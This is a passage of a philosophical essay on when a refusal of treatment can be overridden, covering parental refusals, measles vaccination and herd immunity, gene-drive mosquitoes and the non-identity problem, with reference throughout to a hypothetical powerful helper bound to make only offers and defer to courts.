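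*Overriding parents' medical decisions for their children* (McDougall and Notini, 2014) reviews 72 publications about when health professionals may override parents, and finds nine frameworks. Some concern what happens to the child. The paediatrician Lainie Friedman Ross, for example, would let parents sacrifice some of one child's interests for the sake of the family, as long as they meet that child's basic needs. Laurence McCullough would let parents choose among medically reasonable treatments, but not refuse all of them.

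Other frameworks, unlike Diekema's, judge the parents' reasoning. Rosamond Rhodes and Ian Holzman argue that an adult may refuse treatment for purely personal or religious reasons, but that a parent may not refuse a highly beneficial treatment for a child for reasons that other reasonable people could reject. Another proposal asks whether a parent can rank the options for her child within her own system of values. It seems that a devout Jehovah's Witness could do this very well and still let her son bleed to death, which is a strong reason to judge the outcome rather than the parent.

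### When parents ask for more

Parents sometimes want a treatment that doctors think the child should not have. Charlie Gard, a baby at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, had a rare inherited disease that had severely damaged his brain and left him unable to breathe without a ventilator. An American specialist was willing to try an experimental therapy that no patient with Charlie's form of the disease had received. His parents raised the money to take him to the United States for it, more than £1.3 million.

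In April 2017 a High Court judge ruled that the hospital could withdraw the ventilator, because prolonging Charlie's life was not in his best interests. On appeal, his parents argued that a court should overrule them only if their choice risked significant harm to him. The Court of Appeal rejected that test, but thought the parents would have lost under it anyway, because the evidence suggested that the journey and treatment would prolong his suffering. Further appeals failed, and he died that July, a week before his first birthday.

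The harm threshold is less helpful when parents want a treatment than when they refuse one. Charlie's doctors could not be sure how much he felt. If he felt nothing, the treatment would not have hurt him, though it probably would not have helped him either. McDougall and Notini note that Diekema proposed his conditions only for refusals. Diekema's requirement that a treatment be proven would stop a court from forcing an experimental drug on a child, but it does not help the court decide when to stop parents from trying one.

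An offers-only agent with an experimental drug would be in the American specialist's position. If it offered the drug and the parents freely accepted, its rule would allow it to go ahead. A competent adult can decide for herself whether a risky treatment is worth it, but a child depends on her parents, who may accept something that hurts her. Parents of a dying baby are also likely to accept almost anything. The helper should therefore be confident that a treatment would be good for the child before mentioning it to the parents.

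### What the helper can still offer

When the five-year-old's mother refuses, the helper should first ask why. Diekema thinks a court should ignore a parent's reasons, but a helper that can only make offers needs to know them. If the mother believes the injection causes the disease, evidence may persuade her. If she trusts her aunt, who is a nurse, more than a stranger, the helper can offer to talk to the aunt. It should also leave when the mother asks, since a very persuasive helper could wear her down without giving her a better reason.

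When parents refuse one treatment, the helper can often offer another. Parents who will not let their newborn have an injection may accept vitamin K drops by mouth. According to Wilkinson and Nair, the drops are much better than nothing but seem to prevent less bleeding than the injection, although no randomised trial has compared the two. Diekema gives the example of a child with cancer who is in agony because his parents refuse painkillers, fearing that they will kill him. Diekema would first try hypnosis and other drug-free methods, and would ask the state to insist on opioids only if these failed. A hospital may also be able to operate on a Jehovah's Witness child without transfusing blood.

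A very able helper could do more of this than any hospital. It might develop a blood substitute that Jehovah's Witnesses accept, so that nobody has to decide whether to override their refusals. This would be a better use of its abilities than winning court cases against them. But a substitute would not have helped families who rejected all medicine, and developing it would take too long to help a child who is already bleeding.

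The girl's father may also have authority to consent. Asking him is different from trying one relative after another until somebody agrees, because he was entitled to decide before anyone knew what would be offered. In England, one parent's consent is legally enough for most treatments. But the helper should tell both parents that it is asking, and not wait for the mother to leave the room before asking the father. If they still disagree and a lot depends on the answer, a court may have to decide.

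An older child who is Gillick-competent can agree to a treatment that her parents refuse, and some American states have a similar rule for mature minors. A thirteen-year-old with diabetes whose parents rely on prayer might well want insulin. The helper should make sure she knows that insulin exists and that she is allowed to ask for it. Because she will still have to live with her parents, the helper should also find out how accepting treatment would affect her at home. This does not help the five-year-old, who is too young to give valid consent.

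### Going to court

If everything else fails, the helper can report the case to a child-protection agency and offer the cure to whoever a court puts in charge. This is roughly what happened to Cheryl Labrenz, whose doctors got consent from a guardian. The helper would be making an offer that the person in charge could decline, and would never touch the girl.

But a nurse might have to hold the child's arm, and the police might have to keep her mother out of the room, because the helper made a telephone call. A landlord who asks a court to evict a tenant is partly responsible for the eviction, even if he doesn't carry the furniture out himself. In the same way, the helper would share responsibility for any force the state used at its request.

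Asking a judge is still better than acting alone. The judge can hear the mother, ask other doctors and refuse the request, as the court did in Colin Newmark's case, and either side can appeal. These safeguards depend on the judge's independence. A helper that could predict which argument would sway each judge, or file so many cases that nobody read them properly, could win almost every time. It should give the court the evidence against its own case, offer to pay for the mother's lawyer, and accept the result if it loses.

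Sometimes the result depends on whom the court chooses to decide for the child. Phillip Becker, a Californian boy with Down's syndrome, had a heart defect that would gradually disable and kill him. His parents, who had placed him in an institution as a baby, refused to let surgeons repair it, and in 1979 an appeal court let their refusal stand. A couple who had got to know Phillip while volunteering at the institution later went to court and became his guardians, and he had the operation in 1983. The courts had first asked whether the state should overrule his parents, and later who had really been acting as his parents. The second question was better for Phillip because it led the court to give the decision to people who loved him and knew what his life was like.

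The helper also has to decide whether to warn the mother that it will go to court if she refuses. Keeping quiet would be deceptive, but the warning puts heavy pressure on her. If coercion means threatening to leave someone worse off than she should be, the warning is coercive only if the decision is properly hers. She has no right to let her daughter die of a disease that one safe injection would cure, so warning her is no more coercive than telling a driver that drink-driving is illegal. Threatening to take parents to court over vitamin K drops would be coercive, because that choice falls within their discretion. The helper should therefore mention court only when it believes the case meets something like Diekema's conditions.

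The court route is compatible with the offers-only rule if the rule's purpose is to stop a powerful agent from imposing its own judgement on people, as long as an independent court can refuse. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to force help on a family that has declined it will object that the helper is still forcing help on the family through the court, but they must then also object to what the judge did to save Cheryl.

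### Judging human parents from outside

All of these standards depend on people roughly agreeing about what harms a child. *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science-fiction story Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote partly to illustrate points about the nature of morality, describes a case where they do not. The crew of a human spaceship are horrified to meet aliens who eat most of their own children. The children are conscious and die slowly in great pain. In the chapter *The Super Happy People*, the crew's leader, Akon, explains that the humans want to respect the aliens' choices and nature, but that the children do not share the choice and are "unwilling victims".

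Akon is speaking to a member of a third species, which is far more advanced than humans and has abolished its own suffering. She then makes the same complaint about humans. When Akon protests that humans chose to keep pain, she answers that this choice matters less to her species than to his, and that human children do not share the philosophy behind it. When they are hurt, "they only call for it to stop". Later, Akon himself wonders why adults only partly numb the area when a ten-year-old is screaming with a broken finger.

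Whether an intervention meets Diekema's last condition, that most parents would find it reasonable, depends on which planet's parents are asked. Most baby-eating parents would reject any interference, most human parents would agree to save the alien children but not to abolish pain, and most of the visitors would agree to both. The condition is a good safeguard in a society whose parents are mostly decent, because it stops officials from imposing unusual views, but it doesn't protect children in a society where nearly everyone does the same terrible thing to them. Without the condition, though, whoever is strong enough to enforce a judgement would get to decide.

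The children's cries are better evidence, because they do not depend on anyone's philosophy. Both the alien children and the ten-year-old want the pain to stop. But the five-year-old would also scream at the needle, and she would almost certainly be glad of the cure later. The ten-year-old may come to share her parents' view that some pain is part of a good life, while the alien children who are eaten will never come to share their parents' view. So the crew can object to the baby-eaters without accepting everything the visitors want to do to humans.

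The visitors want to remove bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble from every human, adults included. They offer compensation, such as learning to make art that humans enjoy, but the crew soon realise that they cannot refuse. Their plan goes far beyond what the children's cries could justify, and it ignores the adults' refusal. But the visitors have a point about the broken finger, and they could have offered the ten-year-old and her parents a better anaesthetic.

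## When a refusal harms people who had no say

If the five-year-old's disease were contagious, her mother's refusal of the injection would also put the baby next door at risk, because the girl might infect the baby. The competent adult's refusal has been final so far because she is the one who stays ill, but if she can pass the disease on, other people may become ill too. An agent that respects every refusal may therefore leave people who never refused anything worse off.

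### How many refusals measles allows

In a population where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others, according to CBS News' *U.S. loses its 26-year measles elimination status* (2026). Two doses of vaccine protect about 97 per cent of the people who receive them.

Let *n* be the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune, *e* the share of vaccinated people whom the vaccine protects, and *v* the share of the population that is vaccinated. If people mix at random and nobody is immune from an earlier infection, each case infects *n*(1 − *ev*) others. An outbreak dies out if that number stays below one, so *v* must be greater than (1 − 1/*n*)/*e*. With *n* at 15 and *e* at 0.97, about 96 per cent of people must be vaccinated.

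| Share vaccinated | Infections per case, *n* = 12 | *n* = 15 | *n* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 92.4% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 97% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

At 85 per cent vaccination coverage, each measles case infects about 2.6 others, who each infect 2.6 more. Coverage is about that low in Broward County, where WLRN's *Florida's surgeon general wanted to repeal vaccine mandates* (2026) gives an immunisation rate of 84.7 per cent. Among American children starting kindergarten in 2025–26, 92.4 per cent had both measles doses, down from 95.2 per cent six years earlier, according to KSL's *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (2026).

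On the middle estimate, fewer than four people in a hundred can go unvaccinated before measles spreads. Babies count towards that limit, because doctors normally give the first dose at 12 to 15 months. About one American in a hundred is under a year old, although antibodies from their mothers protect some babies for a few months. Some people with weak immune systems cannot have the vaccine either, and it fails in about three of every hundred people who get it, so they and the babies depend on their neighbours being vaccinated.

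The formula underestimates the risk of an outbreak where refusals cluster. A county can average 96 per cent vaccination coverage while one of its schools is at 60 per cent, and measles will still spread through that school despite the county's high average.

According to IBTimes AU's *US Measles Cases Surpass 5,000 for First Time Since 1991* (2026), the United States had 2,289 confirmed measles cases in 2025 and more than 5,400 in 2026 by mid-November, with almost 600 people in hospital. Three people died in 2025. States had reported ten deaths in 2026 by November, though federal officials had earlier accepted only some of the states' reports. About one case in six in 2026 was in a child under five. On 17 November, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. According to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles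 elimination status* (2026), the same strain had circulated continuously for at least a year in each country.

### Infecting someone and failing to save her

What others may do about a refusal depends greatly on whether it harms the baby or only fails to help her. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the operation. McFall died within weeks, yet few people think that surgeons should have taken the marrow by force.

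One way to tell failing to save someone from endangering them is to ask how the third party would fare if the refuser had never been there. McFall would still have died, so Shimp failed to save him. The baby would be safer if the infected girl next door lived somewhere else, which suggests that the girl is a danger to her. The girl is not to blame, and neither she nor her mother wants to hurt anyone. But people may still object to a danger that nobody intends, as pedestrians may object to a driver who never has his brakes checked.

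Under the test, refusing vaccination is partly a failure to help. A vaccinated neighbour is slightly better for the baby than an absent one, because an infected visitor will then meet some people who cannot pass the virus on. In withholding that extra protection, the refuser is more like Shimp. Her refusal also does no harm unless she catches measles, but it raises the chance that she will one day pass it to somebody, probably without knowing, since people with measles are contagious for about four days before the rash appears.

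Some mandatory vaccines protect only the person who gets them. Florida law requires schoolchildren to be vaccinated against tetanus, which people catch from dirty wounds and never from one another. If that requirement is justified, it must be for the child's own sake.

### One refusal among many

Libertarians hold that the state may use force only to stop people from wrongfully harming others, not to promote the general good. If even libertarians ought to accept compulsory vaccination, the case for it is very strong.

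The philosopher Jessica Flanigan compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air. The shooter may hit nobody, but he has no right to put bystanders at risk, and freedom of religion would not give him that right. Her comparison takes into account the baby's right not to be infected as well as the refuser's right to refuse. It has a weakness, though, because the shooter can stop endangering people by putting down his gun, while the refuser has to accept a vaccine into her body or stay away from other people.

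A second difficulty is that one refusal barely affects the spread of infection. In a town of 10,000, one more unvaccinated person raises the number of infections per case by about 0.0015. Jason Brennan tries to answer this in *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016). He imagines ten sharpshooters about to execute an innocent child. Their bullets will arrive together, and any one would kill her. They invite you to fire an eleventh shot. The child will die whatever you do, but it would still be wrong to join in, and others could rightly stop you. Brennan explains this by the clean hands principle, that people must not take part in collectively imposing unjust harm or risk, even if their own contribution makes no difference. He thinks this duty is sometimes enforceable and that refusing a vaccine breaks it.

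*Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018) points out that the eleventh bullet would be enough to kill the child by itself, whereas one unvaccinated person is not enough to cause an outbreak. A libertarian can therefore condemn the sharpshooter without accepting any principle about groups. In the article's closer comparison, many people each send a harmless packet of code to the same website for fun. Nobody intends any damage, but past a certain threshold the packets may bring the site down. If it would be wrong to send the packet that crosses the threshold, the clean hands principle seems right after all, but only near the threshold. On this argument, a state may compel vaccination when coverage is close to the level at which outbreaks begin, and must stop compelling it once coverage is safe again.

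Measles does not fit that picture well, because the threshold is less sharp than it looks. If each case infects *R* others on average, and *R* is below one, a single imported case leads to an expected 1/(1 − *R*) cases in total, counting itself. That is about 2.5 cases at 99 per cent coverage and about 8.8 at 97 per cent. Both levels are above the threshold, but in a city of 100,000, the 2,000 extra refusals at the lower level add more than six expected cases each time someone brings measles in, or roughly one three-hundredth of a case per refusal. Some of those cases would be among the refusers, but others would be among babies. The harm from one refusal is therefore small and uncertain, like the harm from refusing vitamin K, but much of it falls on other people's children.

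Bernstein (2017), in *The Implications of Libertarianism for Compulsory Vaccination*, makes two more fundamental objections. First, Brennan needs to explain why people may drive cars, which are far more dangerous to others than an unvaccinated child. Brennan says that a risk is acceptable if allowing it benefits everyone, as he thinks driving does. But this makes a risk's acceptability depend on how much good it does, and libertarians deny that the state may restrict freedom to do good. Bernstein also thinks that the clean hands principle would let governments ban far too much. One inefficient car barely harms the environment, but millions of them together do a great deal of damage, so a government could ban them, along with many other things that libertarians want to leave alone.

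Bernstein concludes that libertarians must find better arguments or change their principles, and that if a deep commitment to liberty means standing by as herd immunity collapses, people should give up the commitment. That is a fair choice to put to a libertarian state, but it is more awkward for an offers-only agent, because people want that agent to be bound by its rule even when it is sure that breaking the rule would do good. A very able agent could trace some small harm to others from almost any refusal, so if small contributions to a collective risk were enough to set a refusal aside, the agent could set aside almost any refusal.

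### From a five-dollar fine to the Amish schools

During a smallpox epidemic in 1902, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its residents to be vaccinated. A pastor called Henning Jacobson refused, saying that a vaccination had made him ill as a child, and the authorities fined him five dollars. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the US Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice Harlan wrote that nobody could have real liberty if each person could use his own body and property regardless of the injury to others. The Court also suggested that the state could not require vaccination if it would seriously damage a particular person's health. The law did not allow anyone to be vaccinated by force, so Jacobson could pay the fine and remain unvaccinated.

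In 1922 the Court allowed schools to exclude unvaccinated children even when there was no epidemic. Five years later it used *Jacobson* to justify letting Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. The state's grounds were that her children would be a burden on society. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Buck was no danger to anyone, but officials only had to describe her future children as a harm to other people for the argument from third parties to apply.

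Every US state now requires some vaccines for school, and most allow religious exemptions. *Federal Court Rules Against Amish Families in Religious Exemption Case*, from the anti-mandate newsletter tdefender, lists four states that do not allow them: California, Connecticut, Maine and New York. West Virginia's position is being disputed in court.

New York abolished its religious exemption in 2019, after an outbreak in an Orthodox Jewish community. The state later fined three Amish schools for admitting unvaccinated children. Amish parents and school representatives sued in *Miller v. McDonald* and lost. In December 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeal court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, which let parents withdraw children from lessons with LGBTQ storybooks on religious grounds. On 30 June 2026 the appeal court ruled against the Amish again. WKBW's *Chautauqua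 Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* quotes the appeal court's view that the burden on the Amish "may be serious", but was not the kind of interference with a child's religious development that had troubled the Supreme Court in *Yoder*. The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and by early November it had not said whether it would.

The Supreme Court justices may be changing their minds about religious exemptions to vaccines. In September 2026 they rejected an emergency request from a Catholic mother in New York, but two of them would have granted it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *As SCOTUS Rejects Emergency Appeal for Religious Exemption to Vaccines*. By contrast, the Court had remarked in *Prince* that freedom of religion does not include the liberty to expose the community to contagious disease.

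Siri (2026), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, stresses in *Round Two for Religious Freedom* that these are Amish children in private Amish schools on Amish property. That reduces the danger to outsiders, but Amish families shop, travel and visit hospitals, and measles has spread in Amish communities this year. They also have babies, who did not choose to live among unvaccinated people. When the Amish won in *Yoder*, the harm of leaving school early fell on the children who left, whereas going unvaccinated can also harm a neighbor's baby.

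The plaintiffs also argue that a state that lets children skip vaccines for medical reasons must let them skip for religious ones. They have a point, because an unvaccinated child spreads measles just as easily whatever the reason. But a community can safely leave fewer than four people in a hundred unvaccinated, and in Florida religious exemptions alone reached 4.6 per cent in 2023. A child with leukaemia has no alternative to an exemption, so it seems right to keep the few available for people like her.

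Refusing can be reasonable from a parent's point of view. Physicians for Informed Consent (2026), a group that campaigns against mandates, estimates that the vaccine causes a fever-related seizure in about one child in 640, and says that before 1963 about 99.99 per cent of Americans with measles recovered fully. Such seizures are frightening but seldom do lasting damage. If one measles case in 10,000 ended badly, the risk to each child was very small, but in a country with four million births a year, where nearly every child caught measles, about 400 children a year came to harm.

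Florida has gone furthest in the other direction. In September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, said that every vaccine mandate "drips with disdain and slavery" and asked what right he had to tell people what their children should put in their bodies. But a parent who refuses a vaccine for a child is also deciding about someone else's body. The state's health department can drop four required vaccines on its own, including the one for chickenpox, but only the legislature can remove the measles requirement, and CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions* reports that nobody filed a bill to do so in 2026. The department also withdrew a plan to allow exemptions for moral or ethical beliefs. In October a legal petition delayed its plan to drop the four vaccines, as Pedersen (2026) reports in *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*.

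Florida's vaccine mandates are all still in force. But the share of its kindergarteners with every required vaccine has fallen from 93.3 per cent in 2020 to 88.9 per cent, because children taught at home need no vaccines and any parent with a religious objection can get an exemption.

### What payments and mandates achieve

An offers-only agent could try to raise coverage by making better offers, though these might not raise it enough. Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested one such offer in Sweden in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), with about 8,300 adults under 50. They promised some participants 200 kronor, about $24, if they had a first dose of a Covid vaccine within 30 days of becoming eligible. The payment raised uptake by 4.2 percentage points from 71.6 per cent. Messages meant to persuade, including some about how vaccination helps others, had no clear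 effect beyond that of a simple reminder.

Some people feared that paying would make vaccination look suspicious or teach people to expect money. The same research group looked for these effects in a later study and found none. Most of the money went to people who would have been vaccinated anyway, but the cost was still only about $430 for each additional person vaccinated. American states that offered lottery tickets instead had much less success.

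California is the closest comparison for mandates. It abolished religious and other personal vaccine exemptions for schoolchildren from 2016. Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this raised measles vaccination coverage among kindergarteners by 3.3 percentage points. Medical exemptions rose by 0.4 percentage points, probably because some parents found doctors willing to grant them.

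The Swedish rise was larger, but it started from a much lower level. More than a quarter of the Swedes would not have had the vaccine within the month, and the payment persuaded about 15 per cent of them. Many of them were probably just slow. Californian coverage was already in the low nineties, so a rise of 3.3 points meant reaching about two in five of the remaining children, whose parents included people with firm objections. If payments reached 15 per cent of unvaccinated American kindergarteners, coverage would rise from 92.4 to about 93.5 per cent, and each measles case would still infect about 1.4 others. A rise of 3.3 points would reduce that to about 1.1. These estimates are rough because they apply results from one vaccine and country to another, but they suggest that a mandate does more than a small payment and that neither would be quite enough.

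A larger payment might work better. The usual danger of paying parents more than their costs is small here, since the measles vaccine is good for nearly every child, and the agent could pay any family whose own doctor had confirmed that it would be good for theirs. Some parents would still refuse. An Amish father will not change his mind for $24, and may not for $24,000, if he thinks that vaccination shows a lack of trust in God.

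Whether a school vaccine mandate is coercive depends on what the child was entitled to beforehand, and the two sides in *Miller* dispute that entitlement. A mandate can look like an offer too, since it gives parents a school place on condition that the child has the vaccine. But children are normally entitled to go to school, so excluding a child for refusing a tetanus vaccine looks like a threat. Excluding her for refusing a measles vaccine might not be a threat, if nobody is entitled to expose other people's children to a serious risk of measles.

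### Mosquitoes that nobody can decline

A helper can offer a vaccine to each person separately, but malaria may one day have a remedy that cannot be offered this way. The World Health Organization estimates that the disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa.

An animal normally passes a given gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that gets passed to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Scientists have used one to collapse caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. If it worked outdoors, it could protect every child in a region, including those whose parents are poor, have no clinic nearby or take no interest in malaria. But the modified mosquitoes would spread throughout the region, so no family could opt out on its own.

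Requiring every resident's consent would let any one of them veto the protection of all the children. Researchers therefore usually ask for individual consent only from people they study directly, for example by collecting mosquitoes in their bedrooms or taking their blood. For the release itself they seek community consent, which a village or town gives through its leaders, meetings or a vote after a long period of explanation.

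Community consent is closer to a town's authority to build a road or add fluoride to the water than to a patient's consent to surgery. A woman who votes against releasing the mosquitoes has not agreed to it just because her neighbours did. The decision can still be legitimate, provided it is fair and open to challenge, because nobody has sole charge of the air above a village. Only female mosquitoes bite, so a project that releases only males does not touch the objector's body.

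Whoever draws the boundary of the community can decide the result. In 2016 residents of the Florida Keys voted on a trial of modified mosquitoes against dengue and Zika. Across the county, 58 per cent were in favour, but in Key Haven, the suburb where the trial was to take place, 65 per cent were against. The company eventually released its mosquitoes elsewhere in the Keys. A helper that could choose between the county and the suburb would have the same unfair advantage as one that could choose a patient's guardian. The problem is worse with a gene drive, because it could cross several national borders, and the people in its path have no common vote.

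Target Malaria, an international research group that hopes eventually to use gene drives, began working in Burkina Faso in 2012. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile modified male mosquitoes in a village called Bana. On 11 August 2025 it released a second type in another village, Souroukoudingan. These males carried a genetic change meant to make most of their offspring male, but no gene drive, so the change would die out. The group said that national regulators had approved the release and that the villagers had agreed to it. Local campaigners had opposed the work for years, arguing that its effects were unpredictable and that Africans were being used as test subjects. Within two weeks of the release, the government ordered the whole project to stop and its samples to be destroyed.

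It is hard to say whose refusal this was. The military government had taken power in a 2022 coup, so no voters had authorized it to decide for them. But it was the only body that could speak for the country, and the villagers of Souroukoudingan could not consent for people living further downwind. The children most likely to die of malaria had no part in either decision.

Someone who blocks the release of gene-drive mosquitoes harms third parties differently from someone who spreads measles. The local children would still have malaria if he had never lived in the village, so he is not the source of the danger. But he does more than Shimp, who only refused to give his own marrow. He stops someone else from helping, like a man who holds a lifeguard back from a drowning swimmer. Whether he wrongs the children depends on whether he has good grounds for blocking the release. Scientists have never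 released a gene drive in the wild, and it might be impossible to recall, so for now a cautious villager or government has good grounds. Those grounds would be much weaker if a reversible version had worked safely elsewhere for ten years.

### Ways round a refusal

An agent that isn't allowed to compel anyone can often protect the third party directly. During a measles outbreak, doctors can give babies an early dose of vaccine from six months of age, and antibodies if they have already been exposed. The agent could offer both to the baby's parents, and vaccination to everyone in her household. The agent could also offer schools and clinics better ventilation, because the virus stays in the air for up to two hours. A family that has been exposed might agree to stay at home for three weeks if someone paid their wages and brought them food.

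These precautions protect the baby less than vaccinated neighbours would, and her parents have to do the work. It can seem unfair that they must filter their air because the family next door refuses an injection. But a very capable agent could almost eliminate that burden, for instance by inventing a vaccine that works from birth. The neighbours could then refuse vaccination without endangering her, so nobody would need to persuade them.

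The same approach is promising for malaria. Bed nets, preventive drugs and the malaria vaccines that African countries began introducing widely in 2024 can be offered to one family at a time. A single injection that protected a child for life would make a government's decision about the mosquitoes much less important. Until such an injection existed, though, malaria would go on killing children whom the mosquitoes might have saved.

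An offers-only agent may invent a vaccine that protects a newborn without her neighbours' agreement, because the vaccine does nothing to them. The agent must not release a vaccine that spreads from person to person like a cold, because that would enter the neighbours' bodies against their wishes.

### Whether defending others breaks the rule

When none of these methods is enough, the agent has to know whether its rule allows it to act against the refuser. It is dangerous to tell a powerful agent that protecting third parties is an exception, allowed when the good it would do outweighs the refusal, because the agent would estimate that good itself. Carrie Buck's case shows how easily officials can find a benefit to society when they are looking for one.

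The better answer is that the requirement of consent itself allows defence, because it protects the baby as much as anyone else. A right to refuse lets a person decide what happens to her own body, but it doesn't permit her to do things to other people's bodies. The baby has not consented to being infected with measles, so someone who keeps an infected neighbour away from the baby is upholding the requirement on the baby's behalf.

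This answer also limits what others may do to the refuser. He has no right to expose the baby, so they may keep him at a distance, but it does not follow that they may inject him. If he is willing to stay away from school, or from the clinic where newborns wait, he removes the danger without being vaccinated. *Jacobson* and the New York law both left people some such alternative, though an expensive one. Holding a man down to vaccinate him would be justified, if ever, only when he insisted on exposing others and nothing less could stop him.

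The risk must also be serious. People impose tiny risks on each other whenever they leave the house, and no one could live under a rule that treated every such risk as an attack. The risk from a single vaccine refusal in a well-vaccinated city is close to that level, whereas the risk from attending a crowded school unvaccinated during an outbreak is well above it. As with parents who refuse a cure, the agent should let a court or legislature decide where the line falls.

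Defence in this sense would let a health officer keep an infected child out of a nursery, but it would not let anyone release the mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. The villager who objects to the release is not exposing anyone to malaria, so the children need defending only against the wild mosquitoes, and the government has forbidden the agent to use its best means of controlling those.

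## People who do not yet exist

Wiping out malaria mosquitoes or letting them live will also affect children who have not been conceived yet. A helper can explain an injection to the five-year-old, and the unconscious stranger may wake up and hear later what was done. But nobody can ask the couple's planned child anything before she is conceived, and by the time she can answer, her parents will long since have taken the cure or gone without it.

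A helper also cannot avoid affecting future people by leaving them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a different sperm or egg would very probably have produced a different person, and that a split-second delay can change which sperm arrives first. A helper who stops a woman in the street to offer her a memory drug may therefore change which child she conceives that night. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many people could claim that they would have been born even if railways and cars had never been invented. An agent that cured a common disease would probably change the identities of almost everyone born within a few generations. Withholding the cure would lead to a different set of people, and nobody in either set could have agreed to either choice.

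### The same child or a different one

Some choices affect how well a future person fares but not whether she exists. Suppose a man buries broken glass in a wood, and years later his neighbour's daughter cuts her foot on it. If she would have been born anyway, he has made her worse off. He cannot defend himself by saying that she had not yet been conceived when he buried the glass.

Other choices determine who will exist. Suppose a child with the couple's disease would have a good life but die at 40, while a healthy child would live to 80. One cure is an injection during pregnancy. The other is a two-month course of treatment for the parents, who must not conceive until they finish it. If they wait, they will have a different child, Beth, instead of Ann, whom they would have if they conceived now.

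| What the couple do | Ann's years | Beth's years |
|---|---|---|
| Conceive now, refuse the injection | 40 | never exists |
| Conceive now, accept the injection | 80 | never exists |
| Take the course and wait | never exists | 80 |

If a couple conceive Ann and refuse an injection that would let her live to 80 instead of 40, she loses 40 years. Suppose instead that the only treatment is a two-month course they must finish before conceiving, and they don't wait. Ann still dies at 40, but she loses nothing, because if the couple had waited, they would have had a different child, Beth, who would have lived to 80. Beth loses nothing either, since she never exists. Most people think the couple should have waited. The non-identity problem is that it is hard to say what they did wrong if, as Parfit put it, "what is bad must be bad for someone".

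When a doctor negligently fails to warn a couple about a genetic disorder, a child born with it may sue for "wrongful life". Most courts have rejected such claims because the child would not exist without the negligence and, if her life is worth living, the negligence has not left her worse off.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that it is not wrong to conceive a child with a low quality of life if the life is worth living and the alternative was to have a different child. He thinks people condemn such choices because a low quality of life usually means that someone has been made worse off, and they forget that these cases are exceptions. That explanation is hard to defend in a case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple sign a $50,000 contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. Without the contract they would have had a different child, and the slave's life is still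 worth living. Yet the contract seems outrageous even to people who keep in mind that the child has not been made worse off.

### Reasons that need no victim

The simplest reply is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the couple wait, the world contains 80 good years instead of 40, and that is a reason to wait no matter which child gets them. Philosophers call such reasons impersonal.

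Impersonal reasons lead to problems when the number of people can change. A billion people with 80 good years each have 80 billion good years in total. A hundred billion people whose lives are barely worth living, each life equivalent to one good year, have 100 billion. If only the total matters, the second world is better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Using the average instead avoids this, but it implies that a couple should not have a very happy child if everyone else were even happier.

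The couple will have one child whether or not they wait, so they can decide without a theory of how many people there should be. They need only accept that, when the same number of people will live either way, it is better if those who live have better lives. This gives a helper a good reason to offer the two-month course and explain why waiting is worthwhile, but it does not give anyone the right to make the couple take it.

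### A complaint held by whoever comes to exist

In another of Parfit's cases, a community buries nuclear waste so that it can live slightly better for the next hundred years. The waste is safe for at least three centuries, but many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about age 40. None of them would have existed if the community had chosen a safer policy.

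Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that the community wrongs these people, and would have even if the earthquake had never happened. He compares the community to a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The driver hits neither of them but still wrongs both by putting them at risk.

His argument relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People assess such principles from general positions, such as that of a pedestrian or an employee. "Someone living in the distant future" is also a position, and anyone in it has reason to object to a serious risk of early death that brings others only a small benefit. The complaint belongs to whoever eventually occupies that position, so nobody has to know who she will be.

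Kumar argues that people judge risk by what they can know when they choose. Suppose doctors tell two people to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. A geneticist might later show that this child never carried the dangerous mutation, but her parents still put her at risk, because they could not have known that when they chose to conceive.

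He has a practical reason for wanting the complaint to belong to someone. People usually put duties they owe to one another ahead of impersonal aims. If duties to future people count only as impersonal aims, a government could too easily decide that protecting today's jobs matters more than limiting climate change.

Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, objects that a reason must be a reason for some actual person. If an employee's interests differ greatly from those of employees in general, her own interests are the ones that matter. Similarly, the position of "future person" may give grounds for objecting to the nuclear waste, but the woman who fills it may have none herself, because she would not exist under the safer policy. Katz (2018), in *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem*, accepts that such acts can be wrong under contractualism but thinks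 this shows only that they are impersonally wrong.

Katz's conclusion seems the most defensible. Kumar is right that a community can know it is being reckless without knowing whom it endangers, but this shows a fault in the community more clearly than an injury to the woman. His worry about priority does not depend on there being a victim. Someone who thinks it is terrible for thousands of people to die at 40 can put preventing it ahead of a slightly higher standard of living, whoever those people turn out to be.

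### Life without consent

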